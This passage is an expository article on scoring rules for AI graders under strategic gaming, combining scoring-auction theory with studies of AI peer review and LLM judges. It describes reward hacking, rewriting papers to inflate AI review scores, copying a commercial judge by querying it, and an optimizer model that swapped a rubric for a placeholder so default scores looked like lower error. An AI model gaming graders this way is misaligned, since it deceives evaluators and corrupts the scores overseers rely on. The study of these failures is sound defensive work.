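# Designing evaluation rules that stay informative when submitters optimize against an AI grader

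## What a grader's score is meant to reveal

An AI grader is an AI system, usually a large language model, that gives a piece of work a score, a ranking or a verdict. Developers use such graders to compare chatbots and to supply the reward when they train new models. Some reviewers of scientific papers use them, and a buyer can have one assess the written part of a bid. Grading by machine is cheap and scales to thousands of submissions, but it also gives everyone whose work is graded a reason to learn what raises the score. Economists studied the same problem long ago in exams, credit ratings and procurement committees, and much of the theory comes from their work.

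The set-up has a submitter, a grader and a designer. The submitter produces the work and may be an author, a bidder, a company or an AI model. The work's true quality is whatever the designer of the evaluation cares about, and the grader measures it imperfectly. Real effort, such as running another experiment or fixing a bug, raises true quality. Gaming raises the score without changing true quality, as when an author rephrases a weak result until it sounds important. When the submitter is an AI model being trained or tested against the score, gaming is usually called reward hacking. The designer uses the score to decide whether to accept a paper, award a contract or release a model. The scoring rule is the function, announced in advance, from what the grader measures to a score, prize or payment.

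In the simplest notation, the score is s = q + g, where q is true quality and g is the amount gaming adds. Submitters differ in gaming ability, meaning how easily they can raise g. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) builds a formal model on that difference.

The rule affects how submitters divide their effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use a classroom example to explain why. A student has a fixed amount of effort to spend. Studying raises both the test score and the homework score, cheating raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score. The teacher sees only the two scores. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If the test makes up the whole grade, an hour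 of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of study adds 2, so the student cheats. If the test and homework count half each, an hour of study still adds 2 points but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies.

### How an AI grader produces a score

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write an AI grader as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of submissions, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples) and R is the verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described the three common forms of AI grader early on, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

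The simplest form of grading scores each submission on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that instructs the model to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to write out its reasoning before the number. This method needs only one call per submission, but the scores tend to be coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so answers of similar quality often tied.

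Showing the grader two submissions and asking which is better removes most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs of answers, separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and direct comparisons 3.9%. Landesberg also found that the grader's choices captured 61.2% of the possible gain over a random pick with direct comparison, up from 21.1% with separate scores, although 500 deliberately easy pairs make the figures look better. Comparing every pair also takes many comparisons, since 100 submissions make 4,950 pairs. The order in which the answers appear can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they ran each comparison both ways and counted a win only if the two verdicts matched. A grader can also rank a longer list at once.

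In the remaining form, the grader compares a submission with a reference answer. This helps most when the grader might not be able to find the right answer itself. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but references still help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding a reference to single-submission scoring raised average accuracy across 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. For a new research paper, there is usually no reference answer.

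### What the designer wants from the score

Discussions of gaming often conflate three aims. A rule is truthful if honest reporting, or an ungamed submission, is each submitter's best choice. A score is informative if the designer can infer true quality, or at least the quality ranking, from it even if submitters have inflated it. The third aim is to give submitters an incentive to do better work.

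A designer can have some of these without the rest. If the designer promises that the score will have no consequences, nobody has a reason to game it, so submissions are honest and the score is as informative as the grader allows. But nobody has a reason to improve either, and the designer cannot use the information without breaking the promise. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes the opposite case, a teacher who cares more about getting students to learn than about ranking them accurately. For that teacher, a test that everyone passes after hard study is a success.

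Shavit and colleagues also use the example of a car insurer to show that accurate prediction and better behaviour can require different rules. The insurer cannot observe how carefully a customer drives. Minivan drivers are often cautious parents, so driving a minivan predicts fewer accidents, but a person who buys one for the discount becomes no safer. Buying a new car, in the example, does make people drive more carefully, because they want to protect it. A discount for car owners therefore improves driving, but it misprices customers who already owned a car and drive as they did before.

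### Inflation and lost information

Gaming always inflates scores, but the amount of inflation a rule allows is the wrong measure for judging it. An example with three submitters, whose true qualities are 8, 6 and 4, shows why.

| Submitter | True quality | Even inflation | Resulting score | Uneven inflation | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 | +3 | 9 |
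| C | 4 | +2 | 6 | +1 | 5 |

If gaming raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A designer who wants the best submission still picks A, even without knowing that gaming took place. A fixed pass mark of 8 now wrongly lets B pass, but raising the mark to 10 fixes this.

Uneven inflation gives a worse result even though total gaming falls from 6 points to 4, because B overtakes A. Any pass mark that A meets, B also meets, and subtracting the average inflation from every score leaves the order wrong. To correct it, the designer would need to know how much each submitter inflated. The scores don't show this, because a 9 might be an honest 9 or a 6 with 3 points of gaming. Uneven inflation can also make the scores less informative before it changes the order. If B had inflated by only 1.5 points, A would still lead, but by half a point instead of the true 2, and a small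 grading error could reverse them.

Uneven gaming wastes submitters' effort, but it doesn't harm the ranking when the better submitters can raise their scores more easily. For example, inflation of 2, 1 and 0 points would turn scores of 8, 6 and 4 into 10, 7 and 4, which widens the gaps. Frankel and Kartik point out that in the standard economic model of signalling, where this condition holds, the designer can recover every submitter's true type despite the manipulation.

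Both patterns appear in AI peer review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a GPT reviewer gave papers a mean score of 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1, against 4.3 from human reviewers. Subtracting a constant would correct the inflated means but would not improve the correlation between AI and human scores, which was only 0.15. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) suggests that gains from rewriting are uneven. With a Gemini model as reviewer, papers first rated 3 rose to an average of 4.55 after a rewrite that made their language about novelty more positive, while papers first rated 8 scored lower after rewriting. Some of this is probably chance, since a paper with an unluckily low first score will tend to do better on any second reading. Rewrites in the negative direction also raised the low-rated papers, to an average of 3.91.

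### The grader as a target

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. The measure may correlate imperfectly with the goal, so that the top scorers are partly lucky (regressional). Hard optimization may push submissions into a range where the old correlation no longer holds (extremal). The measure and the goal may share a cause, so that raising one does nothing for the other (causal). People who want the score for their own ends may exploit the gap between the measure and the goal (adversarial).

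The popular version of Goodhart's law is too sweeping, because a score can become useless for ranking submissions while selecting on it still raises their average quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, model optimization as keeping only the cases whose score exceeds an ever higher bar m. If true quality is normally distributed with variance 4 and the grader adds an independent normal error with variance 1, the cases above a high bar have an average true quality of about 0.8m. Their average quality therefore keeps rising with the bar, but the correlation between their scores and their true quality falls toward zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. In their strong case, very large errors are much more common than very high quality and occur mostly where quality is low, so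 raising the bar drives the average quality of the remaining cases toward its minimum.

An AI grader is unusually easy to optimize against because it scores every version of a paper, whereas a human referee reads a paper once or twice and would not read forty versions. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an automatic rewrite meant to raise a paper's AI review score without changing the science cost about $0.25. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) includes a prompt for generating a set number of rephrased abstracts for one paper with a language model, each more persuasive and none with unsupported claims. A submitter could then keep whichever version scores best.

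Limiting access to the grader does not fully prevent this, because others can copy it. In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent ordinary queries to commercial and open graders and trained smaller models on the replies. The best copy matched the original in 87.0% of pairwise comparisons. They needed to collect only scores for single submissions, because rankings based on those scores agree with the grader's direct comparisons about 89% of the time. A submitter with such a copy could test drafts in private, and the designer would see only the final one.

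Automated search will also exploit faults that no person would think to test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated code from 1 to 5 and another kept rewriting its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then produced prose without any ratings, and the software filled in a default score of 3 for every rating. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference average, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

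### Why agreement with people is not enough

Designers usually justify an AI grader by its agreement with human ratings. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. *PromptOps* (2026) still calls agreement with the intended evaluation policy a central quality criterion. In practice, this means agreement with human annotations, which the paper says should be compared with how much the annotators agree with each other.

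Such a test can mislead even when nobody is gaming the grader. In Landesberg's main experiment, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which looks respectable. But using the grader to pick the best of four answers to the same question captured only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick. Most of the agreement came from the grader giving higher scores on questions that drew good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one question.

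Gaming widens the gap between a grader's measured agreement with human labels and its actual reliability, because agreement is averaged over submissions that nobody wrote with the grader in mind. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one bad submission in a hundred. It would look excellent on any ordinary test, but a submitter who generates 100 independent variants of a bad submission has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one past it. Real variants resemble one another, so the actual chance could be much lower, but the submitter can also keep trying. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* reports that safety graders with high published agreement did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels when judging outputs from attacks on AI models, though the sample held only outputs that another grader had already flagged as harmful. A grader's robustness to gaming therefore needs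 to be tested separately from its agreement.

### Commitment

Submitters respond to the rule they expect the designer to apply, which may differ from the announced one. Commitment is the designer's ability to announce a rule and keep to it after seeing the submissions. It matters because a good rule often looks wrong once the submissions are in. Suppose a funder announces that an AI score will count for little. Applicants then put less effort into gaming the score, which makes it more informative. The funder would then make a better decision by giving the score more weight than announced. But if applicants expect this, they will game the score as though the funder had announced the heavier weight from the start, and the gain in information disappears.

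Frankel and Kartik contrast a designer who can commit to a rule with one who keeps revising it to fit the latest data. The revising designer may reach a fixed point, where the rule is the best response to the submissions it produces, and still decide less accurately than a designer who committed to a rule that relied less on the score. Competition makes that commitment harder to keep. A single bank that ignores part of a borrower's credit data is at a disadvantage against banks that use all of it, even if every bank would have better data if they all did the same.

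## Scoring auctions when quality is measured correctly

In a scoring auction, each bid combines a price with a level of quality, and the highest total score wins. Highway departments in the United States use scoring auctions to buy road repairs, adding a charge to each bid's price for every day the work will block traffic. In the European Union, 57% of public contracts above €150,000 in 2021 went to the best combination of price and quality (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023, *Bidding on price and quality*). The buyer can often check quality with a calendar or a measuring tape, so bidders have little room for gaming. Scoring auctions are therefore a useful benchmark for AI graders, because they show what a scoring rule can achieve when the grader makes no mistakes.

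### Che's model

*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) gives the standard theory. A buyer awards one contract and values quality q at v(q). Delivering quality q costs a bidder c(q, θ), where a lower θ means lower costs. Each bidder knows its own θ, but the buyer and the other bidders know only how likely each value is. The buyer announces a function s(q) that converts quality into points, and a bid of quality q at price p scores s(q) − p.

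In a first-score auction, the winner delivers the quality it offered at the price it offered. In a second-score auction, the winner can deliver any combination of quality and price that matches the runner-up's score. In both formats, losers spend nothing.

Suppose a bidder wins and must deliver a contract worth t points. Its price is then p = s(q) − t, and its profit is

s(q) − c(q, θ) − t.

The rivals' bids affect t, but t is a constant in this expression, so the most profitable quality is the one that maximizes s(q) − c(q, θ), whatever the rivals do. That maximum is the bidder's pseudotype, k, which is the highest score the bidder can offer without making a loss. A winner earns k − t, just as someone would by buying a painting they value at k for t. The contest over price and quality is thus an ordinary price auction in which bidders have values k and bid scores.

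In the second-score format, each bidder does best by bidding a score of exactly k, because a higher bid would only add wins at a loss and a lower bid would only give up profitable wins. In the first-score format, bidders offer a score below k to keep some profit, and they lower the score entirely by raising the price.

Suppose v(q) = 2√q and c(q, θ) = θq, with θ uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and the buyer scores quality at its full value, s(q) = 2√q. A bidder raises quality until the next unit earns as many points as it costs, so 1/√q = θ and q = 1/θ². This is also the efficient quality, since s and v are the same. The bidder's pseudotype is 1/θ. If two bidders have types 1.25 and 1.5, they offer qualities of 0.64 and 0.44 and have pseudotypes of 0.80 and 0.67. In a second-score auction, the first bidder wins and must deliver a score of 0.67, so it charges 1.60 − 0.67 = 0.93. Its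 cost is 0.80, so its profit is 0.13. In a first-score auction, it would offer the same quality at a price of 0.97.

### What the bids reveal

Bidders in this model choose a level of quality, promise it in the bid and deliver it. Their private information is their cost of providing quality, not the quality itself. "Revealing quality" here means that the bids show who can supply the best contract and how good it would be.

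The second-score auction is a truthful rule, because each bidder's score equals its pseudotype. The first-score auction is not truthful, because every bidder bids a score below its pseudotype, but its scores are still informative. Bidders with higher pseudotypes bid higher scores, so a buyer who knows the distribution of costs can infer a bidder's pseudotype from its score. In the example, the quality in the bid also reveals the cost type, because only a bidder with θ = 1.25 offers a quality of 0.64.

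The two formats also give the buyer the same payoff on average. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) proves this for any two auctions that use the same scoring rule, with a score linear in price, pick the same winners and leave the weakest bidder with the same profit.

### Why a buyer rewards quality less than it is worth

Scoring quality at its full value produces the efficient level of quality, but it leaves the winner with more profit than the buyer needs to give. A bidder of type θ could copy the bid of a slightly worse type, θ + d, and deliver the same quality q for d × q less. To prevent this, the buyer has to leave the better bidder at least d × q more profit than the worse one. This extra profit grows with q, so strong bidders earn more when the rule gets more quality from weak bidders.

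The buyer can therefore gain by asking weak bidders for less quality. If the buyer slightly cuts the quality that bidders of type θ supply, it loses v′(q) − θ per unit of quality when such a bidder wins, but it pays less profit to every type with lower costs. With θ uniform between 1 and 2, the share of lower-cost types is θ − 1 and the density is 1, so the best quality for the buyer satisfies v′(q) − θ = θ − 1. This gives 1/√q = 2θ − 1, or q = 1/(2θ − 1)². At θ = 1.5 the buyer wants a quality of 0.25, compared with an efficient quality of 0.44. At θ = 1 no type has lower costs, so the buyer has no profit to save and both qualities are 1.

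To get these qualities, the buyer needs a rule under which a bidder of type θ stops at q = 1/(2θ − 1)². Bidders stop where s′(q) = θ, and the formula implies θ = 1/2 + 1/(2√q), so the rule is s(q) = √q + q/2. At q = 0.25 its slope is 1.5, which matches the type that should stop there. With the same two bidders as before, the winner's quality falls from 0.64 to 0.44 and its profit from 0.13 to 0.08, while the buyer's gain rises from 0.67 to 0.69.

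The table gives averages over all possible pairs of bidders. The first row shows the results for a buyer who fixes quality at the best single level, 0.36, and takes the lowest price.

| Rule | Buyer's gain | Winner's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quality, lowest price wins | 0.600 | 0.120 | 0.720 |
| Quality scored at full value, s = 2√q | 0.614 | 0.159 | 0.773 |
| Quality under-rewarded, s = √q + q/2 | 0.648 | 0.099 | 0.747 |

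Under-rewarding quality reduces the total surplus, but the buyer gets more of it. This is a reason to under-reward quality even when nobody games the score, whereas Frankel and Kartik recommend a low weight on a manipulable score because of gaming. The buyer's reason applies only to a designer who pays the submitters' profits. A conference pays authors nothing, so it has no reason to under-reward quality on these grounds.

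The under-rewarding rule works only if the buyer can commit to it. Once the bids are in, the buyer in the example knows that the winner has θ = 1.25. Raising the quality from 0.44 back to 0.64 would be worth 0.27 to the buyer and cost the bidder 0.24, so both could gain by renegotiating. Bidders who expect this will not bid as the buyer intended. Che shows that a buyer who cannot commit can only use its own valuation as the scoring rule. Quality is then efficient, but higher than the buyer would have chosen with commitment. In the example, being unable to commit reduces the buyer's gain by about 5%.

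Public buyers can often commit to a scoring rule because the law binds them to the published criteria. Asker and Cantillon suggest that, to make the same commitment, a private buyer could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and have a third party audit the scoring, or rely on its reputation in repeated auctions.

### Bidders who differ in more than one way

Bidders in Che's model differ in a single number, but real bidders can differ in many. One builder may have cheap equipment and expensive overtime, and another the reverse. Asker and Cantillon proved that the pseudotype still captures everything about a bidder that affects the auction's outcome. Each bidder chooses the qualities that maximize s(q) minus its cost, and that maximum is its pseudotype, k, which determines how it competes.

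With several private traits, the highest score no longer implies the highest quality. Under the earlier rule s(q) = 2√q, a bidder with θ = 1 and a fixed cost of 0.3 offers a quality of 1 and has a pseudotype of 0.7. A rival with θ = 1.25 and no fixed cost offers a quality of 0.64 and has a pseudotype of 0.8, so the rival wins. That is the right result for a buyer who wants the best deal, but ranking the bidders' quality by their scores would put them in the wrong order. It is also impossible to work out a bidder's separate costs from its score, since many combinations of fixed and marginal cost produce the same pseudotype of 0.8.

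The result requires the score to be linear in price. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) lists a rule used in practice that breaks this condition, the ratio of price to quality. Suppose competition forces a bidder to offer a ratio of r, so its price is rq, and quality costs it θq². Its profit is rq − θq², which is highest when quality is r/(2θ). If stronger competition halves r, the best quality also halves. The bidder can no longer choose quality first and then compete on price, so no single number describes its position. Ratio rules cause problems even when each seller's quality is fixed and public. In *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026), changing the weight on price under a linear rule shifts each seller's bids and costs by a fixed amount, but under a ratio rule a low weight on price can leave a low-quality seller unable to win at any price.

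The bidders' private costs must also be independent. Otherwise a bidder can infer something about its rivals from its own costs, and two bidders with the same pseudotype may bid differently. Submitters who all use the same language model to do the work would probably violate this condition. The second-score auction still works without independence, because bidding k is the best choice whatever a bidder believes about the others.

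Asker and Cantillon also compared scoring auctions with what they call a beauty contest, in which the buyer asks for one offer from each supplier without revealing how it weighs price against quality. With sealed bids and second-price rules, the buyer does strictly worse than if it had announced its true preferences, because suppliers have to guess which quality it wants and there is no gaming for the secrecy to prevent.

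Che's under-rewarding rule is the best possible mechanism when bidders differ in one number, but not when they differ in two. In *Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010), bidders have a private fixed cost and a private marginal cost, each high or low. The ideal mechanism then depends on details such as the number of suppliers, and no scoring auction reproduces it. In simulations across many settings, the best scoring auction captured on average more than two thirds of the buyer's gain from using the ideal mechanism instead of an efficient auction. Bargaining with suppliers one at a time often did worse than the efficient auction.

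### How people bid in practice

Camboni and colleagues tested the theory in a Milan laboratory with 360 participants, mostly undergraduates. Pairs of sellers bid for 15 rounds under a rule that gave 2 points per unit of quality, although a unit was worth about 2.86 to the buyer. Other groups competed on price alone at a fixed quality, or on quality alone at a fixed price.

In the experiment, the buyer got 62.5% of the available surplus from the scoring auction and 66.5% from competition on quality alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but theory had predicted that the scoring auction would be the best for the buyer. Competition on price alone was clearly the worst. Scores in the scoring auction were 14.4% below the prediction and varied much more among sellers with the same costs. As a result, the higher-cost seller won more often, which wasted 6.3% of the surplus, compared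 with 1.6% when sellers chose only quality.

Camboni and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing two numbers at once. Practice helped, and over the last five rounds scores were only 7.5% too low. But inexperience probably doesn't explain everything. When construction firms bid on Californian highway contracts, about 30% of the variation in quality bids remained unexplained after accounting for the contract and the firm, close to the 28% in the laboratory. The result suggests that the designer of an AI-graded contest with a fixed prize loses little by leaving price out.

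### When every entrant pays

In Che's model, losing bidders spend nothing, because bidders produce the quality they offered only after winning. In most AI-graded contests, entrants do the work first. An author writes the whole paper before the grader sees it, and a company trains its model before entering it on a leaderboard. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) extends the theory to this case by splitting costs into production costs, which only the winner bears, and investment costs, which every entrant bears before the auction.

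Let W be a bidder's chance of winning. If it raises quality slightly and raises its price by just enough to keep its score the same, it collects the higher price only with probability W but pays the extra investment for certain. It therefore stops where

s′(q) = marginal production cost + (marginal investment cost) / W.

A bidder with a 10% chance of winning treats each euro of preparation as if it cost ten. The quality a bidder offers now depends on the competition, so the separation in Che's model no longer holds. Bidding one's full pseudotype in a second-score auction is also no longer a dominant strategy.

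Under the buyer's best symmetric rule, a bidder of a given type generally supplies less quality as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a unit of quality is worth 1 to the buyer, investing in quality q costs q²/2, and production costs depend only on the bidder's type θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With n bidders, the optimal quality equals the chance of winning, (1 − θ)^(n − 1). A bidder with θ = 0.5 supplies 0.5 against one rival, 0.06 against four and 0.002 against nine, while the best bidder, with θ = 0, supplies 1 in every case. The ranking by quality stays correct, but the same quality implies a different type when the number of bidders changes.

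The example just given also removes the reason to under-reward quality. Quality costs every bidder the same, so no bidder profits from producing it more cheaply, and the optimal rule scores it at its full value. When costs do differ, how strongly the rule should reward quality can depend on the number of bidders. Andreyanov and colleagues find, for a family of cost functions, that the best reward for quality rises with competition if bidders differ more in production costs and falls if they differ more in investment costs.

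The buyer may do best by picking one firm in advance instead of holding a contest. In a contest, the buyer has to cover the losers' investments indirectly, since firms that expect to lose money stay away. Suppose production costs in the example are 0.3θ and ten firms are available. The buyer's expected gain is 0.200 if it picks one firm in advance, 0.133 if it admits two, 0.178 if it admits five and 0.209 if it admits all ten. Admitting a second firm duplicates the investment but gives the buyer little extra choice. Andreyanov and colleagues prove that the best number of firms to admit is always one or all for a broad class of investment costs, when types are uniform and production costs do not depend on quality.

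With two firms, the best mechanism can also favour one of them even though they look identical beforehand. In one version, both face a minimum score, but only the favoured firm gets a bonus for reaching it. The other firm then stays out if it is weak, and saves its investment. In a numerical example, the gain over both an equal contest and a single chosen supplier was about 3%, which is small compared with the drawback of appearing unfair.

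### Contests without a price

Many AI-graded contests have a fixed prize, such as acceptance at a conference or the top place on a leaderboard. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) models fixed-prize contests as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the item. An entrant with skill v who spends effort e produces a submission of quality v × e, and the best submission wins a prize worth 1.

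In equilibrium, more skilled entrants submit better work, so correct grading identifies the most skilled entrant. If skills are uniform between 0 and 1, an entrant with skill v submits quality ((n − 1)/n) × vⁿ. With two entrants, the best submission has an expected quality of 0.25 and the expected total is 0.33. With ten entrants, the best rises to 0.45 and the total to 0.82, so the designer discards 45% of the total quality. A larger field discourages weaker entrants but still improves the winning entry, because the best of ten entrants is usually more skilled than the best of two.

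Chawla and colleagues proved that this waste has a limit. The expected quality of the best submission is always at least half the expected total quality, for any number of entrants and any continuous distribution of skill. They also showed that, among prize schemes fixed in advance, giving everything to the winner produces the best top submission. Splitting the prize two thirds to one third, as the programming site TopCoder did, lowers the quality of that submission. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) models contests where the main decision is whether to enter and entrants differ in how burdensome they find taking part. It finds that winner-take-all can then fall short of the optimum, though its best submission is always at least a third as good in expectation as the optimal scheme's.

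### What the results assume

All of these results assume that a third party can verify quality and a contract can enforce it, an assumption Asker and Cantillon call essential. If a winner could promise a quality of 0.64, collect 0.93 and deliver nothing, every bidder would promise as much as the rule allowed, and the buyer would learn nothing about costs from the promises. In a contest over finished work, the grader sees what was delivered, so enforcement matters less and the results depend mainly on measuring quality correctly.

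Some buyers can establish quality before they buy. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) adapts the second-score idea to data purchases and suggests public test tasks as one way to learn each supplier's quality. But many data sellers keep their quality private, and when only the seller knows it, the buyer may have to leave quality out of the scoring rule. *Optimal Procurement Design* (2025) finds that, under standard assumptions, an ordinary second-price auction, with a reserve price if needed, is best when extra quality is worth less to the buyer than to the sellers.

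Correct measurement is the hardest assumption to meet with an AI grader. Suppose the grader measures quality as q + g, where q is real quality and g is gaming, and each unit costs a bidder θ for real quality and γ for gaming. The bidder will buy whichever is cheaper. Its pseudotype then depends on the lower of θ and γ, and the mathematics of the auction is unchanged. If gaming is cheaper than real quality for every bidder, the bidder with the lowest γ wins the contract and delivers no real quality.

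## Scoring auctions when the evaluator errs or can be swayed

A buyer has to judge some qualities that it can't measure. When a city wants a street rebuilt at night without pedestrians tripping, one builder may propose steel plates over the holes and another better lighting, and someone has to decide which idea is worth more. Sano and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, use this example to show that Che's model leaves out evaluation errors. An evaluator can misjudge a bid by accident, or a bidder can find a way to inflate its evaluation. Accidental errors make an auction less competitive, but a truthful rule remains truthful. Errors that bidders can influence do more damage, and how the buyer should respond depends on who can exploit them and at what cost.

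### Random error

Sano and Tsuruoka add an accidental error to the measured quality of each of two bidders. The error doesn't depend on what they bid. Each bidder still offers the quality that maximizes its pseudotype, because the error affects only who wins, but the price changes.

In a first-score auction, a bidder with pseudotype v that offers a score of s earns v − s if it wins. Suppose luck can favour either bidder by up to e points, with every value in between equally likely. Raising s by one point then adds 1/(2e) to the chance of winning. The larger e is, the less an extra point buys, so bidders keep more profit for themselves. If μ is the average pseudotype, the equilibrium bid is

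s = (v + μ)/2 − e.

The formula holds when e is large enough that every bidder has some chance of winning. Even the weakest bidder then offers less than it could, because it can win by luck and wants to make a profit if it does. Without errors it would never win, so it would have no profit to gain by offering less.

In the second-score auction, the winner delivers the quality it promised, and the buyer sets the price so that the winner's measured score equals the loser's. If the evaluator overrates a bidder by 0.3 points, that bidder can charge 0.3 more for the same work. The error therefore randomly lowers or raises the score the bidder has to match. A bidder wants to win whenever its pseudotype exceeds that adjusted score, and bidding its pseudotype ensures that it wins in exactly those cases. Bidding truthfully therefore remains the best choice for any distribution of errors and any number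 of bidders.

The table shows the effect when pseudotypes are uniformly distributed between 10 and 12. The buyer's gain is true quality minus price, averaged over all pairs of bidders.

| Largest advantage from luck | Format | Chance that 11.5 beats 11 | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 100% | 10.67 |
| 1 point | First-score | 62.5% | 10.08 |
| 1 point | Second-score | 75% | 10.46 |
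| 2 points | First-score | 56% | 9.04 |
| 2 points | Second-score | 62.5% | 10.00 |

The two formats give the buyer the same average gain when grading is exact, but they differ when the grader makes errors. First-score bids rise by only half a point for each point of pseudotype, so they lie closer together than second-score bids, and a small error is more likely to reverse their order. Sano and Tsuruoka prove that, under their assumptions, the second-score auction picks the better bidder more often and delivers higher average quality. Under some further conditions, it also costs less and leaves the buyer better off.

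More precise evaluation raises average quality and the buyer's gain in both formats. It also lowers the average price, provided stronger bidders don't spend more in total on the higher quality they offer. In the first-score auction, precision both improves the selection of winners and makes everyone bid more aggressively.

Errors of this kind are common. Sano and Tsuruoka cite Hidenori Takahashi's study of construction contracts in Florida, where several engineers scored each proposal independently. About half of the variation in quality scores came from engineers disagreeing about the same proposal. Averaging scores from more reviewers reduces such errors, and so does averaging several runs of an AI grader if its verdicts vary from run to run. Sano and Tsuruoka know of no public buyer that has used a second-score auction, although search engines sell advertising slots by an equivalent method.

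The truthfulness result requires the error to be independent of the bid. An AI grader's errors often depend on how the bidder words the proposal, so a bidder can exploit them by testing several drafts and submitting the one that scores best. Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct this, because the grader overrates the chosen wording every time.

### An official who sells points

Economists first studied swayed evaluators as a problem of bribery. In *Competitive procurement with corruption* (Burguet and Che, 2004), a buyer relies on an official to measure quality, and the official can overstate a bid's quality by up to m. Two firms each submit a quality, a price and a secret bribe. The official inflates the bid of the firm offering the larger bribe if doing so can make that bid win, and only the winner pays its bribe. The firms know each other's costs, and the highest score the more efficient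 firm can offer without making a loss is Δ points above its rival's.

The efficient firm always wins when the official is honest. Burguet and Che show that it can lose when the official is corrupt, even though it can afford the larger bribe. Suppose m is 3 and three offers have the same quality, with prices of 100, 102 and 104 and bribes of 0, 2 and 4. The offer at 102 beats the one at 100 because its larger bribe buys 3 points and its price is only 2 higher. The offer at 104 beats the one at 102 for the same reason, but it loses to the one at 100 because 3 points can't make up a price difference of 4. No offer beats both of the others, so the weaker firm can vary its bribe and price unpredictably, and the efficient firm can guarantee a win only by giving up a lot of profit.

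If m is at most a third of Δ, the efficient firm cuts its price enough to win anyway, and the buyer is better off than with an honest official. If m is larger, the efficient firm wins with probability

1/2 + Δ/(6m).

This is 67% when m equals Δ and 53% when m is five times Δ. Corruption also makes the buyer overpay. When the firms are equally efficient, it raises the price by 2m on average, which the official and the winning firm split equally. Once m exceeds about 1.24Δ, even the efficient firm earns more than it would under an honest official, so the buyer can't count on it to complain.

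Burguet and Che then let the buyer choose the weight α on measured quality, so that a bid scores αq − p, and add a bonus or penalty for a named firm. Inflating quality by m then adds only αm points. If the buyer cuts the weight slightly below 1, it loses almost nothing from the lower quality, because at full weight the last unit of quality costs about as much as it is worth. Even a small cut reduces the value of the official's favour, so the best weight is always below 1.

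Suppose quality q costs the efficient firm q²/2 and costs its rival q², and m is 0.1. If the buyer also sets the best bonus, it gains α − α²/2 − 2αm, which is highest at α = 1 − 2m = 0.8.

| Rule | Efficient firm wins | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, no bonus | 92% | 0.21 |
| Weight 0.8, no bonus | 83% | 0.24 |
| Full weight, bonus of 0.05 for the efficient firm | 100% | 0.30 |
| Weight 0.8, bonus of 0.08 for the efficient firm | 100% | 0.32 |

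Most of the improvement comes from the bonus. Lowering the weight without the bonus saves money but makes the efficient firm win less often, because that firm's real advantage shrinks faster than the value of the bribe. Unlike Che's buyer, this buyer knows the bidders' costs and would use the full weight if the official were honest.

### A favourite chosen in advance

*Procurement auctions under quality manipulation corruption* (Huang and Xia, 2019) reaches a different conclusion about the weight. In its main model, the official favours the less efficient firm before the auction starts, perhaps because of an old connection, and adds the extra m only to that firm's quality.

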